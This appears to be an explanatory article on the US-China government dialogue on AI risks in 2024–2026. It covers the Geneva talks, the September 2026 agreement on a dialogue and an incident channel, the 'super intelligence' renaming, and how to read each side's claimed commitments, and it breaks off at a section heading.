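# US-China Talks on AI Safety and Governance, and the Dispute over Distillation

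## Background to the talks

The United States and China hold official talks on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) and how governments might manage them. Officials first met in Geneva in May 2024, but held no second round that year or the next. In May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to resume the talks, and in September 2026 their governments announced a standing dialogue and a direct line for reporting AI incidents. That same month, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through a technique called distillation, and the Chinese government called the accusation a sign of technological hegemony.

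### Models, chips and the two leading countries

The talks mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and work through long tasks on their own. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software can do so for the bank or for a thief.

A developer can keep a model on its own computers and sell access to it, or it can publish the model's parameters, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. A model with published parameters is called an open-weight model. Anyone can download, run and alter it, and the developer cannot take it back. This makes it harder to keep any promise that dangerous abilities will stay away from people who would misuse them.

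Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI models, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). It comes from specialised chips, and American companies design the best ones. In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. These export controls, rules that ban sales abroad or require a licence for them, have been China's main complaint in every official conversation about AI since.

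Distillation means training one AI model on the outputs of another, so that it gains some of the other's abilities. A developer asks a strong model a large number of questions and uses the answers as training data. Companies routinely do this with their own models. The dispute is about doing it with a competitor's model against the competitor's wishes.

Officials on both sides describe AI as a contest between the two countries. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called them the "AI superpowers" in remarks that Semafor reported, but insisted that America was "the undisputed leader in the world". In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, was only about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, which are American. The research group Epoch AI found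 a wider gap of six to seven months between open-weight and closed models in cybersecurity, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Neither figure covers models that companies have built but not released.

Chinese models trail American ones by only months, which makes it hard for either government to manage the risk alone. If an American model makes some harm possible, a Chinese model will probably do the same within the year, perhaps as a free download. In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Scott Singer (2026) starts his case for talks from the same point, that people can misuse a model anywhere, whether it was made in San Francisco or Shenzhen.

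### From Bletchley Park to Geneva

In November 2023 the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States and China both signed the nonbinding closing declaration, which acknowledged that the most capable models could do catastrophic harm. Later that month President Joe Biden met Xi Jinping at Woodside, near San Francisco, and they agreed that experts from their governments should meet to discuss the risks of advanced AI.

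The meeting took half a year to arrange. Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, and Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, agreed on it in Beijing in April 2024, according to *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, a Reuters article by Martina and Hunnicutt. On the eve of the talks, US officials told the reporters that Washington's policies would not be up for negotiation, which ruled out bargaining over export controls.

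The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Two technology officials led the American team: Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired for China, according to the ministry's account as translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) lists the bodies that sent people:

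| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign affairs | State Department | Ministry of Foreign Affairs; the Communist Party's Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission |
| Technology and the economy | Commerce Department | Ministry of Science and Technology; Ministry of Industry and Information Technology; National Development and Reform Commission |
| Internet regulation | none | Cyberspace Administration of China |
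| Head of government's office | White House | none |

Afterwards each government issued a readout, its own account of the meeting, which did not need the other side's approval. There was no joint statement, and China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) records no concrete decisions. The White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the United States had raised concerns over the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). It did not specify the misuse, but Geopolitechs plausibly guessed that it meant surveillance, disinformation and human rights.

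The Chinese side complained about the export controls and the policy behind them. According to CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which the Chinese government carried on its English website, the delegation "made clear its solemn position on the U.S. restrictions and repression". The Associated Press's *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) gave the last three words as "restrictions and pressure", which sounds much milder. The Chinese side also wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. The White House account does not name the UN but refers to building "global consensus" around safe, secure and trustworthy systems.

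Neither government announced a date for a second meeting. Singer says this was because the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. He adds that Washington rejected a "chips for safety" trade, in which it would have eased the controls in return for Chinese safety commitments.

The delegation list only partly fits this account. China sent officials from its science ministry, industry ministry and internet regulator, so people with technical knowledge may well have been in the room. But the chair was a diplomat responsible for relations with America, and Geopolitechs pointed out at the time that the foreign ministry had not given the job to its arms control department. Beijing seems to have treated the meeting primarily as a matter of US-China relations. Biden and Xi did reach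 one agreement later in 2024, affirming in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden's term ended two months later, and the official talks lapsed.

### Talks outside government

Diplomats sort such meetings by who takes part. Track 1 talks are between officials, Track 2 talks are between private experts, and Track 1.5 talks include both. Participants in Track 2 talks cannot commit their governments, which is a weakness but also lets them speak freely and keep meeting when their governments have stopped.

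The longest-running Track 2 series on AI and national security brings together the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. It began in 2019 and helped lay the groundwork for the official talks in Geneva, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. Its most tangible product is a shared glossary of AI terms, published in August 2024, three months after the Geneva talks. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow who took part, told China Daily that comparing definitions let the group "map out where our risk perceptions actually diverge". If two governments promise to report "incidents" to each other, they will need to agree on which events the word covers.

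While the officials were in Geneva, experts with close government ties were also meeting in Thailand, for a more detailed exchange that had been planned for longer. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) previewed that meeting. In October 2025, during a long period without official talks, former officials, academics and people from industry spent four days in Beijing discussing the digital economy, including semiconductors. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists the participants' points of agreement from that meeting, the eighth in its series.

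It is hard to measure how much this achieved, because most of the testimony comes from participants. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass and R. David Edelman drew on seven years of such talks, stressing the value of sustained dialogue and pointing to shared worries about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks. But when officials wanted to talk again in 2026, some people in both countries already knew each other and each other's terminology.

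### The Beijing summit and the summer of 2026

Some Chinese experts were asking for official talks before the summit was expected. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for the Track 1 dialogue to be revived, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter aisafetychina. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that concern rose at high levels in both countries after the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities, in April. Bessent warned that attackers could use AI against American banks at scale. Singer also saw a change on the Chinese side, where Shanghai AI Lab, a research institute, had built its own tests for extreme risks. An Anthropic co-founder said the lab's results resembled his company's.

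Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. On the second day, Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to stop "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. The quoted phrase comes from Lawder's (2026) paraphrase in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. Bessent also said that China was interested in guardrails because America was ahead. This is an American interpretation of China's motives, and Zhao's appeal in January suggests that China had other motives too.

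Bessent ranked the planned AI talks among the summit's three most important achievements, but the White House's summary of the results, *Fact Sheet* (2026), does not mention AI. It covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, rare earths, beef, poultry and two new boards for trade and investment. Beijing confirmed the AI agreement on 19 May, when a reporter asked about it. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the leaders had agreed on a dialogue between their governments, and that "two leading AI powers" should promote the development of AI and improve its governance.

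The public record of the May agreement consisted of interviews with Treasury Secretary Bessent and an answer from Guo, a spokesman. Both confirmed a dialogue, but their accounts had little else in common. Bessent described a narrow security task, while Guo spoke of "the progress of human civilization". Neither announced a list of participants or an agreed agenda.

Opinion in Congress did not divide by party. Semafor found that Senator James Lankford, a Republican, supported the plan and that Senator Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to it. Senator Richard Blumenthal, also a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and expected "intellectual property theft". Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued for talks in Chow's report, saying that dialogue gives Washington a view of China's progress, failures and vulnerabilities.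 Beijing can reason the same way, and negotiators who expect the other side to be collecting intelligence will share less.

Bessent had said talks could begin within four to eight weeks, which meant by mid-July at the latest. Beijing never confirmed the timetable. Chow reported that the governments had announced few details by 11 July.

In late August a Track 1.5 meeting took place in Beijing, the third round of a series that the Communist Party's International Department and the Asia Society, an American non-profit organisation, had launched in October 2023. Business leaders were prominent at the meeting, which covered US-China relations in general, with AI one subject among many. Wang Huning, a member of the party's top leadership, received the American delegates on 24 August, and they told him that both countries should guard against risks such as those from AI, according to Xinhua's *China's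 top political advisor meets U.S. delegates* (2026). At the dialogue the next day Christopher Nixon Cox, a grandson of President Nixon, said there were "many things with AI that we can agree on" and gave the protection of children as his example, according to China Daily's *Dialogue seeks tangible results in Sino-US ties* (2026). Both outlets belong to the Chinese state and had an interest in showing Americans in agreement.

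On 4 September Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the preparations, that the two governments were planning talks on AI safety risks for mid-September, with Bessent leading for the United States. They would be the first formal bilateral talks devoted to AI since Trump returned to office. Three days later a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry to confirm the plan. Its spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said only that the two sides remained in communication on AI, according to *中美近期将举行人工智能对话？* (2026) on the Chinese-language site 华侨网.

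### Why Washington says "super intelligence"

American and Chinese texts from the autumn of 2026 use different names for the same technology because Trump changed the name used by the US government. He had objected to the word "artificial" as early as July 2025, when he told an AI summit "It's not artificial, it's genius", as quoted in Firstpost's *'It's pure genius': Trump wants to rename 'artificial intelligence' because* (2025). On 29 September 2026 he issued an executive order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Trump's stated reason is that today's systems do far more than imitate human intelligence, so the old name understates what they can do.

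"Superintelligence", usually written as one word, normally means a hypothetical AI that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. The order instead gives the term the definition of artificial intelligence in existing US law, which Giella (2026) quotes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that humans have set. A spam filter probably meets this definition. An American official who proposes talks on "SI risks" is therefore proposing talks on the risks of AI in general, though a Chinese reader could reasonably think the official means AI that surpasses humans.

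Usage varies within the United States. Giella found both "super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" on the websites of federal departments, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". China has also kept the older term. The White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed on "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced the September agreement as a dialogue on "artificial intelligence".

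For now, the difference is only in vocabulary. According to the law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), the order also directs Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to draft a new legal definition of SI for Congress. If Congress adopts a definition that is narrower or wider than the current definition of AI, an "SI incident" in the American text and an "AI incident" in the Chinese text could mean different things.

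## How to read what has been agreed

At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, each government published its own list of results. Since then American officials have described further agreements in speeches and television interviews, and headline writers have sometimes gone further than the officials did. Anyone preparing for the next round needs to know which of these statements the other side would recognise as its own promise. Five questions settle most cases:

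- Is the commitment in both governments' texts?
- Do both texts use the same verb?
- Is there a date?
- Does either text name a body that is responsible?
- Does anything follow if one side breaks the promise?

The first step is to compare the two governments' texts, because each can write whatever it likes in its own readout, and the other often finds it easier to ignore a doubtful claim than to deny it. The verbs also matter. "Established" reports something that exists, "agreed to establish" is a promise, "expect" is a prediction and "should" is only a recommendation. A date makes it possible to tell whether a commitment is late, and a named body makes it easier to know whom to ask about the delay.

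The answer to the question about a breach is no for everything the two governments have announced on AI so far. That alone is no reason to dismiss the promises. Notifications and exchanges of information are confidence-building measures, which lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting what either side may build. When governments keep such promises, it is usually because they want the other side to keep them too.

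### The New York talks

On 20 September, three days before Xi landed near Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held talks in New York with He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who leads on trade. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Bessent focused on getting the incident channel. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats. Neither article records He Lifeng's response, so on this evidence the alert system was still an American proposal that weekend.

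Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) announced the talks the next day and described them as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. By 24 September, China's commerce ministry was calling them the two sides' first dialogue on AI, according to a CCTV News headline that the financial site Wallstreetcn listed under 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The American press used the same description, for example in Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026).

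Chinese state media had already called the Geneva meeting of May 2024 the first dialogue, so calling New York the first starts a new series. A different Chinese ministry seems to be in charge of this one. A foreign ministry diplomat chaired for China in Geneva. In New York, the two sides discussed AI during their eighth round of trade consultations, and the commerce ministry described the result.

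The AI passages that the two governments published after the summit do not name a body to run the dialogue. The best available guess, based on who attended, is that Bessent's Treasury runs it for the United States and He's trade team runs it for China. Either government could give the job to someone else without breaking any promise. If the guess is right, the AI talks now depend more than they did in 2024 on how well the trade talks are going.

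The pace of the New York talks probably also explains why the September texts contain so little detail. An article by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account run by Chinese state media, quotes someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side as saying that time was very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific questions in November. The Americans proposed their alert system on a Sunday. By the following Saturday, both governments had announced an agreement to set up a channel, but nobody had publicly defined what would count as an incident.

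### The two texts of September

The White House published the American text, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September. The Chinese text followed on Saturday. The State Council (China's cabinet) and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs both published it in English, the ministry under the title *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh of the eight items. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI sentences from the White House and from the State Council, whose wording matches the foreign ministry's.

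| | White House, 25 September | State Council and foreign ministry, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
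| Next exchange | "will occur by November 2026" | "will occur in November 2026" |
| Channel | The countries "agreed to establish" one for "SI incidents" | The countries "agree to establish" one for "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | Nothing |

The two governments' sentences on the dialogue and the channel match so closely that they almost certainly come from one negotiated draft. The governments also published closely matching sentences on AI after Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024. Their accounts of the meetings in Geneva earlier that year and in Beijing in May 2026 had little in common beyond saying that the two sides were talking. Matching sentences mean that officials on both sides reviewed and accepted the wording, so the match is the best evidence that the September agreement is definite, though small.

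The difference between "established" and "agree on the establishment" is real but probably minor. The American past tense makes sense if the dialogue began in New York. The Chinese text also implies that the dialogue has begun by referring to the "next" exchange, which Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls the "next round". Translation can also create unintended differences. A Chinese-language caption in Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on the news site Caixin, uses one phrase, "agreed to establish", for both the dialogue and the channel.

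The verb matters more for the channel, because both governments chose the same one and it refers to the future. They had promised to set up a channel but had given no date, and neither text presents it as already working. Some press accounts left this out. The full headline of ChinaTechNews.com's article has the two countries announcing the "creation" of a channel in the style of the nuclear hotline, and Berkowitz reports that some people had likened it to the Cold War's "red telephone".

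The next exchange is due by November under the American text and in November under the Chinese one. A meeting in mid-October would have satisfied only the American text. A meeting in mid-November would satisfy the Chinese text, and also the American one unless "by November" means before the month begins. From 1 December onwards the date has passed on any reading, so this promise is the easiest part of the agreement to check.

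The claim about vocabulary fails because the Chinese government used "AI" even in the name of the dialogue. Xi may not have objected when Trump explained his preference, and the White House may have reported this as consent. Whatever Xi said, an American negotiator could not hold a Chinese counterpart to Trump's preferred term.

The other items on the Chinese list are much more precise than the one on AI. The trade item endorses a US$30 billion reciprocal tariff reduction and records that the leaders gave instructions to carry it out. The last item, on two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta, is easier to verify than the incident channel. In a paragraph after the numbered items, the two militaries agree to conclude a memorandum of understanding (a written arrangement) on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The timing is vague, but the militaries commit to producing a document. The AI item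 contains no figure, mentions no document and records no instruction from the leaders.

When the leaders met on Thursday 24 September, Xi suggested continuing the AI talks, with an exchange of views on the technology's benefits and dangers and a joint effort to stop people from misusing it, according to remarks quoted by ChinaTechNews.com. Both texts include the exchange of views almost exactly as Xi put it, but neither government's sentences on AI mention the joint effort. Outsiders cannot tell who removed it, or whether Chinese negotiators ever proposed it as treaty-style language, but without it the September agreement commits the two countries only to discussing misuse, not to preventing it.

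Trump had described the Chinese position differently that morning. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) quotes him as writing that super intelligence would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. By the end of the day, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi had urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs. One leader's account of the other's position is weak evidence, even when the two are about to meet.

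### What Bessent added in November

On 10 November Bessent spoke in New York to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which also runs Track 2 talks. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes his prepared remarks. Bessent said the coming leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, which was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He added that "we also expect to exchange best practices" for testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command.

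Neither September text mentions testing models before release. Bessent's "expect" is a forecast, and only the US government made it. He may have been describing an agenda that Chinese officials had accepted in private, and China had its own reasons to want such an exchange. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarises the same speech more firmly. A bullet point at the top refers to a "new Shenzhen dialogue" that "will share testing methods", which presents the American expectation as a joint plan and adds a location.

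Bessent also went beyond the agreed wording when he described a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The texts refer to a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents and do not use the words "serious" or "alert". His version is narrower because it would exclude small incidents, but more demanding because it implies a duty to send alerts, not just to have a channel. A week later, EconoTimes noted in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) that public statements still did not cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

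The speech is therefore a good guide to what Washington would like from the dialogue, but not to what Beijing has promised. Chinese sources call for the same caution. Among the practical directions for the November talks, 玉渊谭天 lists rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and how to deal with a failure to report. Such rules would answer the question about a breach, which both September texts leave open. But Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote after the summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", a line that Stan quotes. A bilateral reporting rule is not global governance, but an administration worried about drift will probably hesitate to agree to any penalty.

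### Who said "minimum guardrails"

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit and three days after Washington announced new limits on Chinese access to AI chips. It was their third meeting of the year. Reports soon followed that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI.

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from Trump. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he told NBC that he and Xi had talked about SI and "agreed that we both have a strong interest". He then said, "We think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails". He said they "didn't get into the definition" of "minimum".

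In these quotations, Trump uses "agreed" for the interest he and Xi share. In a separate sentence, he says they both think guardrails are good. The headline combines the two statements, which makes them look like a commitment. The quotations may also not be Trump's exact words. BigGo Finance converts its dollar amounts into yen, which suggests that it worked from a Japanese report and that his English may have been translated into another language and back.

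Another reason to handle that article carefully is its report that the leaders also agreed to maintain the trade truce that expires in January. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report from the following day, Bessent offers no specific results on trade, and the leaders are still to decide the fate of the truce at their next meeting. If the article reported a discussion of trade as an agreement, it may well have done the same with AI.

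The Chinese account is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the government put on its English website the same day. Its one sentence on AI reports Xi saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The word "guardrails" does not appear. The readout uses "agreed" for a plan of action on the relationship as a whole, but for AI it records only a request from Xi.

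The White House published *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026), a release promoting Trump's Fox News interview from Shenzhen. The interview may show a change of mind. In September Trump wanted to leave AI as it was, and in November he saw some use in guardrails. But on the same day, according to BigGo Finance, he also said that he would not allow strong regulations that "control and suppress SI".

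His report of the conversation is quite believable, because Xi had been asking for safeguards since at least September and would hardly have objected to minimal ones. Both men probably now think some limits are sensible. But they have not said what the limits are, who they would apply to or when they would start, so there is nothing to implement yet.

### Whether the November round took place

It is unclear whether the two governments held the round of talks they had promised for November. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described it as due. On 24 November, five days after the leaders had met, the caption in Abiri's article still listed the next dialogue as set for November. There is no confirmed date for a separate meeting of officials, and no known list of participants or result.

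Either government could argue that the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen was itself the promised exchange. The September texts require only that "the next exchange" occur, without specifying the level of the officials, the length of the talks or a separate agenda. China had already counted a conversation held during trade consultations as the first dialogue, and by that standard a few minutes between presidents might count too. But Xinhua's readout does little to support this argument, because it does not describe the Shenzhen conversation as a round of the dialogue. Bessent had also said beforehand that the leaders would "advance" the dialogue, a word that fits a process continuing elsewhere.

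If officials did meet in the last week of November, the evidence will probably come from the same sources as it did for the New York talks, which Xinhua reported within a day and the commerce ministry described within four. A statement from that ministry or the US Treasury giving the date of the meeting and the names of the people who led each side would confirm that it took place. A remark by one official that the two countries "remain in touch on AI" would not, because Beijing was using much the same words in early September, before any talks had taken place.

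A missed date would be a bad sign, but it would not necessarily end the talks. The Geneva series ended this way, with no second meeting and no announcement that there would be none. In 2026, however, both governments put the month in writing, so either can ask the other why it was missed.

### The commitments compared

The table sets each claimed commitment against the five questions. A dash means that there is no second text whose verb one could compare.

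| Claimed commitment | In both governments' texts? | Same verb? | Date? | Responsible body named? | Anything follows from a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regular AI dialogue | Yes | Nearly: "established" and "agree on the establishment" | Only for the next exchange | No | No |
| A next exchange | Yes | Yes: "will occur" | Yes: "by" or "in" November 2026 | No | No |
| An incident channel | Yes | Yes: "agree to establish" | No | No | No |
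| Calling AI "super intelligence" | No: White House only | – | No | No | No |
| Exchanging ways to test models before release | No: Bessent's speech of 10 November | – ("expect") | No | No | No |
| Keeping AI under human control | Not as an agreement: Xi urged it in Shenzhen, and Bessent expected to exchange practices for it | No: "should" and "expect" | No | No | No |
| "Minimum guardrails" | No: Trump on NBC, according to BigGo Finance | – ("good to have") | No | No | No |
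| Human involvement in military decisions | No: Bessent on CNBC, according to AsiaOne; nothing in the Chinese readout of Shenzhen | – | No | No | No |

The dialogue, the next exchange and the channel are the items an agenda can cite as agreed. A delegation can cite the September sentence and ask for a name, a telephone number and a date. If it opens instead with "the minimum guardrails our presidents agreed", the other side can truthfully answer that its own readout records no such agreement, and the meeting will begin with an argument about what was said in Shenzhen.

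The remaining rows are still worth raising as proposals. Human control is probably the most promising, because Xi and Bessent spoke in favour of it within ten days of each other and could both sign a sentence about it without reversing their positions. Testing is harder, since no Chinese official has publicly expressed the same expectation as Bessent.

Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies in Miami. In its September text, the Chinese government said only that the leaders "intend" to attend each other's summits, and Trump has since attended Xi's in Shenzhen. AsiaOne reports that tariffs and the trade truce will take up much of the Miami meeting. On AI, the texts the two governments publish afterward will be better evidence of what was agreed than the interviews. A new date for the dialogue would show that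 the governments still mean to hold it. If both texts named an office to answer the incident channel, that would be the first detail of how the channel works that both governments had put in writing.

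## What each government wants from the talks

By September 2026, Washington and Beijing had settled on bilateral talks about AI risks, run by their trade teams. They could instead have worked through the United Nations, or sent diplomats or technical agencies. They also had to decide whether to discuss only safety or let each side ask for something in return, such as lower tariffs or better chips. The two governments chose bilateral talks led by trade negotiators for different reasons, which help predict which proposals each will accept.

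### Two capitals or the United Nations

China wants to discuss AI both at the UN and directly with the United States. On 28 September, the Monday after the summit, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue with the United States was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo did not answer yes or no. Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports him as saying that China upholds the UN as the main channel and is also willing to keep talking to Washington. He described the bilateral talks as part of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". On this view, the dialogue is a way to manage relations between the two powers, while global rules should be made at the UN.

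Beijing prefers to work through the UN partly because most members are developing countries, and China can expect more support from them than in talks with the United States alone. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025, backs the UN's work on AI and calls on governments to grade AI risks and share information about threats. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation.

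Representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed that organisation's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan are members, and China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) also lists Brazil, Ethiopia and Venezuela. Neither article names the United States as a member. The next day Xi promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years, which suggests how China means to attract more members.

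The new body sits outside the UN system, which is awkward for China because it calls the UN the main channel. The founding agreement addresses this by pledging to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative Xi launched in 2023. But Guterres also said that "a handful of countries" could not govern the technology, a criticism that applies to a dialogue between two countries. For the talks with Washington, the organisation matters mainly because it gives China another place to take proposals that the Americans turn down.

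The Trump administration rejects the multilateral approach. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it promised to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. The president made the case himself on 19 November at the APEC leaders' meeting hosted by Xi in Shenzhen, where he said the technology was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management.

Reports disagree about what Trump then rejected. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relied on White House pool reports, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* gives the phrase, in Turkish translation, as "globalist regulation". The two English words sound alike, so someone may have misheard. The difference matters because "robust regulation" would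 include strict American laws, while "globalist regulation" would mean only rules from international bodies. "Globalist" is probably right, because Trump was speaking to foreign leaders and his adviser Kratsios had already warned against global governance.

Neither version rules out an arrangement between two countries. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump met Xi later that day and that, in the Chinese foreign ministry's account, he called for cooperation on "super intelligence". The same proposal therefore has a better chance in Washington if it requires nothing from the UN.

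### Why the trade teams are in charge

The September texts do not name anyone to run the dialogue. Two days before the Chinese text appeared, China's commerce ministry spokesman He Yadong said that He Lifeng and Bessent had held the first AI dialogue as the leads for their sides, according to CCTV News. That description could mean only that they lead the trade consultations. But Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China would also handle the follow-up work under the trade mechanism, which makes a lasting role for the trade teams more likely.

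The choice on the American side has much to do with Bessent himself. He has described himself as one of the main officials responsible for AI policy and the overall manager of economic relations with China, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Treasury Chief Predicts Oil Price Drop, Slower Inflation as Hostilities End*. The Treasury also had a direct interest. By May it was working with the country's 11 largest banks to make sure they fixed weaknesses that models like Anthropic's Mythos could find, Lawder reported.

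China's reasons are less clear. In July a source told Quartz that Beijing would spend the next month deciding which ministries to send, and that it wanted technical engagement rather than political talks. That would have been a change from the 2024 Geneva talks, where China's chair was a diplomat. But the meeting that followed was between a vice-premier and a Treasury secretary, not technical officials. Beijing may have changed its mind, or the trade consultations may have been the only meeting both sides could arrange before Xi's visit.

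Trade negotiators are senior and meet often, but they do not test AI models. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that few people in either country have both political authority and expertise in testing. It lists nine American bodies that could contribute, from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to the National Security Agency, but finds that none is clearly responsible for diplomacy on AI risk. Chinese candidates for that role include the internet regulator, several economic and technology ministries, the security services and the army. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that each delegation pair senior officials with technical experts, to avoid another mismatch like the one at Geneva.

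Bessent also lacks authority over AI chip sales, which China has wanted most. When CNBC asked him in May about approvals for sales of Nvidia's H200 AI chips, he said he had no knowledge of them and that the Commerce Department made such decisions. If He Lifeng asks for chips in return for a safety commitment, Bessent has to consult Commerce before he can answer.

The two governments use the same negotiators for AI and trade but have not publicly linked the two subjects. In his November speech, Bessent presented the AI dialogue alongside new boards for trade and investment, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). AI therefore has a regular place in the relationship, but not a high one. Before the Shenzhen meeting, US officials said the leaders would focus on carrying out last year's trade agreement, according to Stan's *Xi pitches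 AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026).

It also exposes the AI talks to trade disputes, because He Lifeng, the vice-premier who has to discuss AI incidents with the US government, also negotiates with it on trade. In early November he had a video call with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, who pressed him on farm purchases and rare earths. *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that the Chinese side complained about American economic restrictions.

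### What Washington is after

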